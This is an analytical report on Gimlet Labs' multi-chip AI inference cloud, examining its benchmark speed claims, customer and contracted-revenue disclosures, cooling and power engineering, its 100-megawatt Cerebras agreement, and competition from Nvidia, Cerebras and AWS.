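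The August results still help in judging Gimlet's starting point of 1,000 tokens in 25 seconds, or about 40 tokens per second. Of the 17 providers with a measured speed, 16 were faster than that, and the median was 180 tokens per second. At the median speed, 1,000 tokens would take 5.6 seconds, close to the time Gimlet gave for GPUs with speculation. A typical customer who switched to the Corsair system in Gimlet's example might therefore get answers about three times faster, rather than 13 times.

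Some customers could already buy more speed than that. On Artificial Analysis' tests with 10,000 input tokens, Cerebras's own service started responding after 0.49 seconds and then wrote 1,851 tokens per second. It would finish a 1,000-token answer in about one second, including the delay of the internet connection, which is half the time in Gimlet's best-known example. SambaNova, another chip maker, reached 710 tokens per second and Groq 478. These results don't contradict Gimlet's claim of an advantage at equal energy, because Artificial Analysis doesn't measure the energy these services use. Lagonsin reports that the 3,000 tokens per second Gimlet and Cerebras announced is only a goal.

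Benchmarks that focus on hardware haven't filled the gap either. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced an open benchmark that runs on more than 1,000 chips, but the chip models listed at its launch all come from Nvidia and AMD. In March, MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind the widely used MLPerf benchmarks, published the first demonstration results of a new test, MLPerf Endpoints. They came from AMD, Google, Intel, Nvidia and KRAI, a benchmarking company. The test covers the model gpt-oss-120b and works on any service that a program can reach over the internet, so Gimlet could submit its cloud without sending anyone its hardware.

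### What a fair test would hold constant

The choice of GPU could change the result more than anything else. In November NVIDIA (2026) published MLPerf results for two of its own systems running Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second on average:

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
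| Tokens per second in total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |
| Wait for the first token, for the slowest tenth of requests | At least 2.3 seconds | At least 4.7 seconds |

The newer system had 11 times the throughput per kilowatt, without any chips from other makers. The Vera Rubin results were still provisional, and the multiple would differ for another model or speed. But if Gimlet measured a tenfold gain against a GB300, its system might have little or no advantage over a Vera Rubin. The last row shows that the newer system took twice as long to produce the first token, which is why a test has to report several measures together.

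Test requests should resemble real work. Gimlet used a fixed length of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. Quilici and colleagues argue that fixed-length tests inaccurately measure today's workloads, in which agents build up long contexts and reuse most of the earlier text. According to NVIDIA, the median context in MLPerf's agent sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

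Long contexts would probably reduce Corsair's contribution. The GPU has to read a much larger KV cache each time it checks a draft, and faster drafting doesn't shorten that step. The draft model also has its own cache, and the model's weights leave only about 0.4 GB of a Corsair card's fast memory for all users' caches. An operator could add more cards, but that would use more power.

Both systems should also give equally good answers. Providers can gain speed by storing the weights in fewer bits or limiting the length of answers, and they sometimes introduce bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares commercial services with the firm's own copies of the same models on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts. Of 103 services, 24 scored below the firm's copy by a statistically significant margin. For gpt-oss-120b, services scored between 78%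 and 104% of the firm's own result. Speculative decoding itself needn't lower accuracy, but other parts of a service could.

A buyer would also want to know the price. In the November results from Artificial Analysis, Cerebras finished an average task in 0.9 minutes for $0.76, while the cloud company CoreWeave took 11 minutes and charged $0.07. Cerebras was 12 times as fast and about 10 times as expensive. Gimlet's March claim was for equal cost, but its September figure of 5 to 10 times is only for equal power, so specialised chips could match that figure and still be too expensive for many customers.

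The systems should be compared at several speeds, with each system tuned as well as possible for each speed. MLCommons asks participants to do this and plots only measured results, because a smooth line between two points can suggest performance that a system never reached. Gimlet's September post includes a similar chart of throughput and interactivity. Measured points with the hardware named would make its claims much easier to check.

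An outside tester could measure the speed and accuracy of Gimlet's cloud with only an account. Power is harder to measure, because a customer can't see how many chips are working on a request or what else they are doing. Gimlet would have to report the power used by the whole system, including the GPUs, specialised chips, CPUs, the network between them and the cooling, and let someone check the measurements.

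## Who are Gimlet's customers, and how firm is its revenue?

Gimlet says it has large AI companies as paying customers and contracts worth billions of dollars, but it has not named the customers or said how much of the money it has earned. Paying customers would be stronger evidence for Gimlet's speed claims than its own benchmarks, because a large AI company can test the service on its own models before committing money.

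### From eight figures to billions

In March 2026 Asgar told TechCrunch that Gimlet was already generating eight-figure revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multichip inference cloud startup Gimlet Labs receives $80M* (2026). The period is unstated, so the figure, somewhere between $10 million and $100 million, could be a year's sales or one strong month's sales multiplied by twelve. Gimlet's press release linked the figure to the company's launch in October 2025, so it may have been five months old when Asgar cited it.

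Gimlet Labs wrote that its customer base had tripled in the five months since launch, while Asgar told TechCrunch it had doubled in four months. Both would be true if the customer base grew by half in the first month and then doubled by March. Gimlet has not said how many customers it has, so tripling could mean growing from two to six or from 20 to 60.

The new customers included one of the top three frontier labs, which develop the most advanced AI models, and one of the top three hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud computing services. Gimlet also said it was running proprietary frontier models, which their owners rarely entrust to an outside inference company. This is a meaningful sign of trust, because a lab could lose its main asset if the model's weights leaked. But we can't tell from this how much the lab was paying, or whether Gimlet was handling ordinary users' requests or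 only running a trial.

By September the company was using a different measure, contracted revenue. Asgar and colleagues wrote that Gimlet had "added billions" of it since March, and the company said in its press release that this revenue was for Gimlet Cloud, the service it runs itself. SiliconANGLE described it as billions of dollars of customer orders.

The March figure was for revenue, while the September one is the total value of contracts that probably run for several years, so the two don't show revenue growing from tens of millions to billions in six months. If the contracts come to $2 billion over five years, they would bring in an average of $400 million a year, which would still be very fast growth, at 4 to 40 times the revenue at launch.

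Gimlet may also keep much less of each dollar of cloud revenue than of each dollar of software revenue. Its early business included installing software in other companies' data centres, where the customer pays for the chips, but Gimlet has to provide the chips in its own cloud. The former Intel executive who now works at Gimlet told Sekar and Lyons that hardware usually makes up about 70% of the annual costs of a neocloud, a newer cloud company that specialises in AI computing.

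### Who might have signed the large contracts?

The September announcements identify no new large customer. The press release and Raghuram and colleagues both mention the same frontier lab and hyperscaler as in March. According to Z Potentials, Asgar told Bloomberg only that the customers include AI labs and the unnamed financial firms.

The former Intel executive divided the market differently when she spoke to Sekar and Lyons. Her first group was the frontier labs, and her second was sovereign clouds, which countries or regions support so that they don't depend entirely on foreign providers. These clouds often buy several makes of chip to diversify their supply but lack the engineers to run models on all of them. Her third group was young AI companies that buy tokens in bulk. She gave ElevenLabs, Notion and Harvey as examples but didn't say that any of them was a customer.

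She also said that frontier labs and sovereign clouds can install Gimlet's software in their own data centres, while the young companies mostly use Gimlet's cloud. This makes the September figure a little puzzling, because the billions are for the cloud, and young companies that can't yet commit to hardware are unlikely to have signed for that much.

More likely, one or more very large companies have reserved capacity in Gimlet's cloud. That would spare them the initial cost of building it themselves when, the executive said, their spending is already squeezing their margins. If so, a handful of customers probably account for most of the contracted revenue.

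### Is OpenAI a customer?

OpenAI is the frontier lab that press reports have linked to Gimlet. Around May 2026, in the week Cerebras planned to go public, The Information reported that OpenAI had hired Gimlet to help optimise its models for Cerebras chips. OpenAI uses these chips for Codex-Spark, a faster version of its coding tool. The Information attributed the hiring claim to what Asgar had "told people", so it came indirectly from Gimlet.

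Its September article on the three tranches reportedly said that Gimlet told investors OpenAI could spend more than $100 million a year, and that OpenAI replied that it was not yet a paying customer. Gimlet's announcements don't mention OpenAI, and Gimlet does not appear to have responded publicly.

The forecast and the reply can both be true, since a company can expect to spend $100 million a year without having paid anything yet. But the reply affects how much weight the forecast deserves. At $100 million a year, OpenAI's spending alone would match or exceed Gimlet's entire revenue at launch, and would make up between half and nine-tenths of the combined total. An investor who relied on the forecast was therefore relying heavily on one customer's future decision.

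OpenAI's reply is also compatible with Gimlet's claim to serve a top-three frontier lab. The lab may be another company, such as Anthropic or Google, or it may be OpenAI, with a signed contract under which payments start only when the service does. Gimlet might also count as a customer a company that is still testing the service for free. That would make the March announcement much less impressive, but no public information confirms that Gimlet does this.

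The reply is harder to reconcile with the report that OpenAI had hired Gimlet several months earlier, since hiring normally involves payment. Gimlet may have done the work as an unpaid trial in the hope of a larger contract, or Cerebras may have covered the cost to help its own customer, but both are speculation. OpenAI may also have meant only that it was not yet paying for Gimlet Cloud. Tuning a model for Cerebras chips is engineering work, and OpenAI could run the tuned model on Cerebras machines it gets elsewhere.

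The billions in contracts probably don't come from OpenAI alone. At exactly $100 million a year, a five-year contract would be worth $500 million, while "billions" normally means at least $2 billion. OpenAI could account for most of the total only if it had agreed to spend far more per year or to keep spending for far longer.

### From a possible sale to recognised revenue

A sales pipeline is a list of deals a company hopes to make. Companies often multiply each deal's value by its chance of success, so a $100 million sale with a 30% chance counts as $30 million. Gimlet's forecast for OpenAI is part of this pipeline unless OpenAI had already signed. The "gigawatts of datacenter pipeline" in the September post refers to places where Gimlet might run chips, not to possible sales.

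Gimlet starts working with a large customer well before the main purchase. According to the former Intel executive, it studies the customer's models and limits on power or delay, then uses simulations to recommend a mix of chips. Next it designs the smallest data-centre unit that could do the job and plans how to scale it up. She said some AI companies use Gimlet to experiment with combinations of hardware, so a well-known lab could work closely with Gimlet for months without ordering much.

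Once the customer signs, the company can announce contracted revenue, a term with no standard definition. A cautious company would count only the minimum payments the customer has promised to make whether or not it uses the service, but others might add expected usage above that minimum or optional extra years. If a customer expects to spend $2 billion but guarantees only half, only $1 billion of the contract is firm.

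Under US accounting rules, the company recognises revenue as it provides the service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a customer pays $200 million in advance, the company can spend the cash on equipment immediately, but it can count the payment as revenue only as it supplies the computing.

Suppose a customer signs a $2 billion contract in September 2026 for five years of service, starting when the capacity opens. The dates and amounts are invented. In the first case, all the capacity opens in January 2028. In the second, half of it doesn't open until January 2029, and the five years of service for that half start then.

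| Year | Revenue if all capacity opens on time | Revenue if half opens a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0 | $0 |
| 2027 | $0 | $0 |
| 2028 | $400 million | $200 million |
| 2029 to 2032 | $400 million a year | $400 million a year |
| 2033 | $0 | $200 million |
| Total | $2 billion | $2 billion |

In 2026, the company could truthfully announce $2 billion in contracted revenue and then recognise none of it for more than a year. In the meantime, it would have to pay for chips, buildings and staff. A delay leaves the total unchanged but halves revenue in 2028, when the company may have the most trouble paying its debts.

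Gimlet is already delivering some service, including the private deployments with Cerebras that Lagonsin describes. But as Ticong points out, it has not disclosed how much of its contracted revenue it has recognised. It also hasn't published the contracts' lengths, start dates or minimum payments.

### Cancellation and dependence on a few customers

The value of a long contract depends partly on how easily the customer can leave. Under the strictest kind, often called take-or-pay, the customer owes the money even if it never uses the service. Other contracts let the customer cancel with notice and a fee. If the customer in the example left at the end of 2029 and paid one more year's charges as a penalty, the company would collect $1.2 billion instead of $2 billion.

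Customers can also ask for the right to cancel without penalty if the capacity isn't ready by a certain date or the service is slower than agreed. These conditions would matter a lot for Gimlet, which is installing unusual combinations of chips and hasn't yet reported reaching its speed target with Cerebras. Its contracts may not include such terms, but customers buying speed have good reason to want them.

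Falling prices could also reduce Gimlet's revenue. The former Intel executive said inference prices are falling, which puts pressure on neoclouds' income. A fixed-price contract would protect Gimlet on paper, but a customer that could buy the same tokens elsewhere for half the price would push to renegotiate. Gimlet might agree to keep a customer that provides most of its revenue.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Gimlet's cloud brings in $500 million a year, $400 million of it from one customer, and costs $450 million a year to run. If hardware makes up 70% of those costs, Gimlet owes $315 million a year for it even when the machines are idle. If the large customer left, the remaining $100 million in revenue would cover less than a third of that. If Gimlet then resold the capacity for 40% less, its revenue would recover to $340 million, still $110 million below its total costs.

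Gimlet might not need to offer such a discount now, because chips are scarce. Raghuram and colleagues write that companies are leasing GPU capacity at record prices. But a contract that starts in 2028 would run until 2032, and the shortage could be over by then. Gimlet also chooses its mix of chips to suit each large customer's work, so a specialised system may be harder to resell than a standard group of GPUs.

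Cerebras has a similar dependence on OpenAI. Weinberg reports in *Cerebras' Plum OpenAI Deal Is a Double-Edged Sword* that OpenAI committed on Christmas Eve 2025 to buying billions of dollars' worth of Cerebras chips. A commitment that large can help a supplier raise money and build at a much larger scale, but it also gives the customer great power over the supplier.

Outsiders know the date of that commitment from securities filings. US public companies generally also have to report how much signed work they have yet to deliver, and whether any customer provides at least 10% of their revenue. Gimlet is private, so it doesn't have to disclose either.

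## What does it take to put different chips in one data centre?

Gimlet has to open data centres that hold several kinds of chip before it can earn most of its contracted revenue. Operators normally avoid mixing chips because having thousands of identical servers lets them order in bulk, teach technicians one set of procedures and move a job from a broken machine to any working one. Raghuram and colleagues note that operators also standardise networks, power and cooling. AI labs reinforced the habit by training their models on huge clusters of a single kind of accelerator.

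Builders also prefer uniformity. ASHRAE, an engineering society that publishes guidance on cooling, reports that builders increasingly use standard, factory-made power and cooling units to keep up with demand. This saves time only if different rooms need the same units.

### Two temperatures of water

The clearest difference between Nvidia's and Cerebras's machines is the temperature of their cooling water. In both, liquid runs through metal plates pressed against the chips and carries the heat away. Nvidia's newest servers take in liquid at up to 45°C and release it at about 55°C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Outdoor air is almost always cooler than that, so in many climates big radiators outside the building can cool the liquid without large refrigeration machines called chillers.

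Cerebras makes each processor, about 21.5 centimetres on each side, from a whole silicon wafer. In the CS-3, its previous system, one wafer gives off about 25 kilowatts of heat. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that water reaches the wafer at about 21°C. Outdoor air can't cool water that far on a warm day, so Cerebras's Oklahoma City site has a 6,000-ton chiller plant, which can remove about 21 megawatts of heat. A site with 100 megawatts of CS-3s would need nearly five such plants.

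The machines also need different amounts of water. The water's temperature rise, in degrees Celsius, is about 14.3 divided by the flow in litres per minute per kilowatt. The table applies this formula to figures from Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) and from SemiAnalysis, including its later article on Cerebras's newest system, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026).

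| | Nvidia NVL72 rack | Rack with two CS-3s | CS-4 rack with three wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 135 kW (GB300) | 55 kW | 125–135 kW |
| Water temperature at the inlet | Up to 45°C | About 21°C | – |
| Litres per minute per kilowatt | 1.5 (GB200) | About 4 | 1.5–1.7 (forecast) |
| Temperature rise | 10°C | 4°C | 8–10°C |

An operator with both kinds of machine could cool everything with 21°C water, since Nvidia's servers can use warmer water but don't need it. That would be simple but would waste electricity. If a chiller uses one megawatt of electricity to remove five megawatts of heat, a site with 60 megawatts of GPUs and 40 megawatts of Cerebras systems would need 20 megawatts for chillers on a hot day if everything shared a cold loop. Separate loops would cut that to 8 megawatts, because only the Cerebras systems would need chilling. The operator has to reserve power for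 the hottest day, so the 12 megawatts saved could run almost 90 more GB300 racks.

Separate loops require a second set of pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. The liquids may differ, because Nvidia uses a mixture of water and propylene glycol while the CS-3 uses deionised water. Cold pipes can also collect condensation in the warm, humid rooms that Nvidia's servers tolerate.

The CS-4 may remove part of the problem, because standard pumps and pipes will suit it if the SemiAnalysis forecast is right. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) describes the new cooling system in detail but gives no inlet temperature. In September, after the CS-4's launch, Raghuram and colleagues still used the two companies' inlet temperatures as their example of a plumbing problem.

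### Power and network connections

Power per rack is becoming less of an obstacle. If an operator wires every rack position for 135 kilowatts, a rack of CS-3s leaves 80 kilowatts of its position's electrical capacity unused. A CS-4 rack uses nearly all 135. But the CS-4's power supplies are air-cooled, so a room that combines CS-4s with Nvidia's fanless Rubin servers would still need some air conditioning.

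Within a rack, Nvidia connects its GPUs through its own network, NVLink. Cerebras says NVLink carries 260 terabytes per second across 72 Rubin GPUs, or 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU. A CS-4 wafer can exchange only 0.3 terabytes per second with everything outside it. According to StorageReview, the CS-4 connects to other makers' accelerators through RoCE, which moves data directly between machines' memories over Ethernet. At the wafer's full rate, the 2.6-gigabyte cache from the contract example would take about 9 milliseconds to arrive.

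Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet sometimes has to send data through a CPU's memory to get it from an Nvidia chip to an AMD one. He said the company nearly always tries to overlap these transfers with computation.

The network limits how far apart the machines can be, and Serrino told Sekar and Lyons that distance matters more for finer splits than for separating prefill from decode. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of optical fibre. Xie and colleagues put the delay between two CS-4 wafers connected through switches at 3 microseconds, so 100 metres of fibre would add little. An operator could therefore put the Cerebras systems in one hall, with their own cold water, and the GPUs in the next. Putting them 100 kilometres apart would add half a millisecond each way, which is more than the time allowed for each token at 3,000 tokens per second.

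### Spare parts and failures

Mixing chips also means keeping more spares. If a site's machines are all alike and fail independently, and it expects four failures while it waits for replacement parts, it needs nine spares for a 99% chance of not running out. If it has two kinds of machine and expects two failures of each, it needs six spares of each kind, or 12 in total, for the same protection.

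Large models make failures more serious on Cerebras systems. One wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory, so the operator spreads a large model over many wafers, each running some of its layers. If a model needs 40 wafers and each is out of service 0.1% of the time, all 40 are in service only 96% of the time. The operator needs either spare wafers ready to take over or a second copy of the model.

Cerebras designed the CS-4 to make replacements quicker. Each wafer sits in a removable module whose valves let technicians disconnect it without draining the rack's water, and sensors cut its power if they detect a leak or condensation. The rack can take electricity from up to six feeds, with one or two in reserve. These features should shorten repairs, but Cerebras hasn't published failure rates for the new system.

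GPUs can act as a backup for the Cerebras systems. Asgar and colleagues say their software can start decode on other hardware when the preferred chips are full. It could presumably do the same after a failure, so users would get slower answers instead of none. Cerebras's chips would be much less useful as a backup for GPUs, because they are poorly suited to prefill.

For the same reason, choosing the wrong mix is expensive. Xie and colleagues note that buyers fix the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when ordering machines that should last five years or more. Reasoning models have already raised the need for decode by writing longer answers, and agents then reduced the amount of prefill computation by reusing stored caches.

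### The 100-megawatt agreement with Cerebras

On 28 September 2026, Cerebras agreed to supply roughly 100 megawatts of CS-4 systems over one to two years. Gimlet will operate them and plans to offer them in its cloud in 2027. The companies didn't disclose the price. Asgar told Cherney that Gimlet would use the systems for frontier models and sell mainly to companies that build their whole product around AI. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, called the deal evidence that customers can easily install its machines beside other makers' hardware, but Gimlet's business depends on customers finding this difficult enough to pay someone else to do it.

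At 125 to 135 kilowatts per rack, 100 megawatts would power about 740 to 800 racks, holding 2,200 to 2,400 wafers. Xie and colleagues calculate that about 40 wafers could serve 256 requests at once, each with up to a million tokens of context, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At that rate, the whole order could handle around 15,000 such requests at a time. It could handle more if the texts were shorter, or if GPUs stored some of the data that would otherwise fill the wafers' memory.

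The companies' target of up to 3,000 tokens per second looks plausible for the hardware. In August Xie and colleagues expected the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second for each user on frontier models, twice the CS-3's speed. But in May SemiAnalysis expected OpenAI to get less than 1,000 tokens per second from Cerebras's hardware on models with over a trillion parameters and a million tokens of context. The target will probably be hardest to reach on long texts. Asgar says Gimlet plans to reach it "at production scale".

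According to Lagonsin, the combined system of GPUs and Cerebras wafers already running in private deployments came out of several quarters of joint work with customers. These deployments are good evidence that the combination works outside a laboratory, although the companies haven't disclosed the system's size or the models it runs. It probably uses CS-3s, since Cerebras only began shipping the CS-4 in the third quarter of 2026.

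Cerebras aims to release its next system, the CS-5, in 2027, with speeds of up to 5,000 tokens per second on the largest models. Some of Gimlet's CS-4s may therefore arrive after the CS-5 goes on sale. The two systems share a rack design, so Gimlet should be able to upgrade without rebuilding the room.

### How much capacity does Gimlet have?

Gimlet has announced a pipeline of "gigawatts", which could include anything from early talks with a landlord to a signed lease. Asgar and colleagues say its "managed capacity" is "quickly scaling to hundreds of megawatts". Neither figure is the capacity now running. In March, Asgar predicted "tens, if not hundreds, of megawatts" in the near term.

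Gimlet also runs its software on customers' hardware, so it could manage 300 megawatts of capacity while paying for only a small part of the equipment. If that figure includes future Cerebras systems, they could account for a third or more of it.

Gimlet's September post and the reports on the Cerebras deal don't name a site, a landlord or an electricity supplier. Ticong advises companies that might resell or install Gimlet's service to check its live capacity, its delivery dates and which processors are available at each location.

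### What would 100 megawatts cost?

Xie and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that 40 Cerebras systems draw one megawatt and cost over $20 million in hardware, or at least $500,000 per wafer. The power figure matches the CS-3. A CS-4 wafer draws nearly twice as much power but should cost about the same to make, so each megawatt of CS-4s should cost less.

The actual price is probably higher than $500,000. In May SemiAnalysis estimated that the parts for one CS-3 and its memory server cost Cerebras about $450,000, so a $500,000 price would leave very little profit. The same article compares one wafer with about $1 million of competing hardware, so $1 million is a second price to try.

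| Price per wafer | Cost per megawatt of CS-4s | Cost of 100 megawatts | Compared with the $300 million round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $11–12 million | $1.1–1.2 billion | About 4 times |
| $1 million | $22–24 million | $2.2–2.4 billion | 7 to 8 times |

Neither estimate includes the building, the chillers, the outside network or the GPUs that would run prefill. If Gimlet spent the whole round on wafers, it could buy only 13 to 26 megawatts' worth. One gigawatt of the same hardware would cost $11 billion to $24 billion, so others will have to pay for most of the pipeline.

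Customers could pay in advance, as OpenAI has done for Cerebras. OpenAI lent the chip maker $1 billion at 6% interest and waives the interest if Cerebras repays the loan in computing capacity. OpenAI also reimburses costs such as rent and power. In return, it received the right to buy shares for almost nothing, which could give it as much as 12% of the company. If the supply agreement ends for any reason except a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately. A similar loan would cover most of Gimlet's wafers at the lower price.

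Lenders could accept the hardware and customer contracts as security. If they covered 80% of a $1.2 billion order, Gimlet would have to pay the other $240 million, leaving $60 million of its $300 million round for everything else. At the higher price, Gimlet's 20% share would be more than the whole round.

A landlord could spread the cost of the building over years of rent. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet already obtains some capacity from other companies. But data-centre space is also scarce. Dina (2026) reports in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* that the shortage squeezed Cerebras's margins in 2026, and its shares fell 10% even though its revenue had nearly doubled.

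Chip makers also finance their customers. Raghuram and colleagues say Nvidia is working with investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centres. According to Sekar and Lyons, most neoclouds have given a single chip maker a significant share of their equity in exchange for capacity, on terms that prevent them from buying elsewhere. Gimlet could hardly accept such terms, since its product combines chips from different makers. Cerebras might instead accept payment over time or a share of the revenue, but the companies haven't said whether their agreement includes either.

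### Is electricity the limit?

Asgar and colleagues argue that power is becoming the scarcest resource in AI. They write in a post that AI data centres used about 18 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and that this should triple by 2030. They give no source for these figures and don't make clear whether 18 gigawatts is the average draw or the most the sites could use. An average draw of 18 gigawatts would come to about 158 terawatt-hours a year, but sites with a maximum draw of 18 gigawatts would use about 95 if they ran at 60% of capacity on average.

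Power can be the limit even when it is fairly cheap. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 megawatts all year would cost $70 million. The wafers would cost $220 million to $480 million a year if Gimlet spread their price over five years. An AI company would be willing to pay more for electricity, but it may have to wait years for a power station or a grid connection.

Still, a shortage of chips could hold Gimlet back first. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that chip supply was another major constraint. Cerebras had a $25.4 billion backlog in the summer, according to Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026), and it has to deliver 750 megawatts to OpenAI by 2028. If Cerebras falls behind, Gimlet could have power and a finished building but no wafers to put in it.

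It is also unclear how much power the new wafers will save. Cerebras claims that the CS-4 produces ten times as many tokens per watt as the CS-3, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best, because the CS-4 does twice the work with 1.8 to 2 times the power. Cerebras may be comparing the two systems at a single speed that the CS-3 can reach only with very few users.

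Whatever the true gain is, higher efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce electricity use. Suppose a 10-megawatt site produces 4 million tokens per second and new equipment doubles its output per kilowatt. If customers want at least 8 million tokens per second, the operator will sell 8 million and still use all 10 megawatts. Electricity use would fall only if the operator couldn't sell all the extra tokens or chose not to make them.

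Gimlet's own figures support this. Asgar and colleagues cite a projection that token numbers will grow another 20-fold by 2030, and expect AI data centres' power use to triple. For both to happen, the industry would have to produce roughly seven times as many tokens per watt. With no gain in efficiency, that many tokens would take about 360 gigawatts.

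## Can Nvidia, other chip makers and AI labs do the same without Gimlet?

Other companies can already do much of what Gimlet does. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced that they would combine their machines themselves, using Nvidia's GPUs to process prompts and Cerebras's wafers to generate answers. Gimlet also combines GPUs with Cerebras wafers, and it counts both companies as partners.

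### The case for an independent company

Chip makers want to sell their own chips, so Nvidia is unlikely to tell a customer that AMD's GPUs would do part of a job more cheaply, or to write software that makes switching easy. Gimlet makes no chips, so it can recommend whatever suits the work. But once it has taken delivery of roughly 100 megawatts of Cerebras systems, it will have a strong reason to send work to them.

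Buyers have their own reasons to avoid relying on one supplier. Suppose an operator plans to spend $1 billion on GPUs and has software that can move its models to another maker's chips within weeks. It can ask both makers for bids, and a 10% discount would save it $100 million. If one maker delivers late, the operator can buy from the other. These benefits would remain even if mixed systems were no faster, so this part of Gimlet's case depends least on the speed claims.

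A customer that uses Gimlet to become less dependent on Nvidia becomes more dependent on Gimlet, but leaving should be fairly easy. Sekar and Lyons describe Gimlet's software as starting from an ordinary PyTorch program, so a customer that left would keep its model and lose only Gimlet's tuning.

Many people in the industry believe that software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, ties customers to Nvidia's chips. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that this "CUDA wall" is a misconception. If he is right, Gimlet can add new chips without much trouble, but so can its competitors and larger customers.

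### Nvidia's own pair of chips

Nvidia entered this market with Groq 3 LPX, the rack it built on the technology it had licensed from Groq for $20 billion.

LPX avoids much of the delay that occurs when many GPUs share a small piece of work. On most networks, two chips have to coordinate each transfer and may have to wait for a free link. With LPX, a compiler schedules the link and clock cycle for each piece of data before the job starts. A chip can send the first 320 bytes of a result while it is still computing the rest. This lets many chips work on the same layer without communication delays cancelling out the time saved.

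The method seems to work well on long texts. Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,382 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B with 10,000 tokens of context, and almost the same speed with 100,000. On a set of coding questions, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second. Nvidia ran the system in its own data centre, so cloud customers may get different speeds.

Nvidia also offers the three ways of dividing a model that Gimlet describes. LPX can handle decode, the feed-forward parts or drafting. Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software for managing inference, coordinates the two machines when they share a layer.

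For the very large models that Gimlet wants to serve, Nvidia's main figure is "up to 35x" as much throughput per megawatt, which it marks as a projection on its product page. The comparison, described in a separate Nvidia post, is with GB200 NVL72, a system from the previous generation, and assumes a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a 400,000-token context and 400 tokens per second for each user. Part of the gain probably comes from the chosen speed, because the older system may be able to serve only a few users that fast. That speed is less than a seventh of what Gimlet and Cerebras are aiming for.

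NVIDIA (2026) announced on 24 August that LPX was in full production. The cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it, and Groq, which still runs its own cloud, planned to be among the next. Nebius said developers would reach the faster service through the interface they already use, so Gimlet isn't unusual in hiding different chips behind a single interface. Vera Rubin NVL72 had also shipped by 17 November, according to NVIDIA's quarterly results.

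A buyer content with Nvidia can therefore split its inference between two kinds of chip without Gimlet. It would also avoid most of the trouble of fitting different machines into one building, because LPX uses Nvidia's standard rack design. Gimlet could also buy LPX racks, but it would then compete with Nebius on the same hardware.

Gimlet would still appeal to buyers who want an alternative to Nvidia or who already own chips from several makers. But it can't outspend Nvidia, whose revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion. That is about $1.27 billion a day, more than three times all the money Gimlet has raised.

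### Cerebras as supplier and competitor

AMD found a cheaper way to get fast decode by partnering with Cerebras in July to split inference between their chips. *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026) contrasts this deal with Nvidia's purchase. By November, AMD's GPUs were processing prompts in Cerebras's cloud, while Cerebras's CS-3 systems generated the answers.

Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that this arrangement produced five times as many tokens per megawatt as CS-3s alone, with no loss of speed per user. The measurement comes from one afternoon in November, when Cerebras switched a shared gpt-oss-120b service from the old arrangement to the new one.

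A fivefold gain suggests that prompts had been taking up at least four-fifths of the wafers' capacity. Even if the GPUs used no power, each wafer would have to generate five times as many tokens as before. If the GPUs used as much power as the wafers, each wafer would have to generate ten times as many. The gain would be smaller for customers with short prompts and for agents that reuse most of their earlier text.

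The result is better evidence for mixing chips than Gimlet's own test, because it comes from a working service. It also shows that Cerebras can build a system that mixes chips and run it for customers. But Cerebras made the measurement itself and compared the mixed system only with its wafers alone, so the result doesn't show how much better the mixed system is than a good GPU system.

Other data-centre operators can buy the same arrangement in two forms. The full version includes software that routes requests, processes prompts and sends the KV cache to the wafers. The smaller version covers only decode and the transfer of the cache, and the operator supplies the rest. Gimlet could use the smaller version with its own planning software, but any other operator with good engineers could do the same.

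Gimlet had early access, but so did Amazon Web Services (AWS), General Compute and Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. AWS is probably the most serious threat. Operators can choose their own prefill chips, so AWS can pair Cerebras's wafers with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and sell the combination to the many companies that already rent its servers. Companies that only want fast answers from a cloud would then have little reason to sign a separate contract with Gimlet. Gimlet could still appeal to customers who want chips that AWS doesn't stock, or who want the system in their own buildings.

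#### The agreement between Nvidia and Cerebras

The December agreement goes further because it is between two companies that compete for the same customers. The first version combines Nvidia's GB300 systems with Cerebras's CS-3s, and Dynamo manages both. Nvidia says that it will be available in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026 and that installation in customers' own data centres has begun. The companies plan to add Vera Rubin, the CS-4 and the CS-5 in 2027.

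They are also exploring Nvidia's rack design and NVLink Fusion, which opens Nvidia's fast chip network to other chip makers. If Cerebras adopted both, some of the physical differences that Gimlet now has to manage would disappear.

Cerebras shares jumped about 26% on the news, as Reuters reported in *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). It is too early to judge the product because, according to Voltgrid News, the companies announced no benchmarks, power figures or customers.

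Still, the agreement weakens the argument that only an independent company will combine rivals' chips. Nvidia agreed even though it sells LPX for the same purpose as Cerebras's wafers. It had good reason to agree, since every customer for the joint system also needs Nvidia's GPUs.

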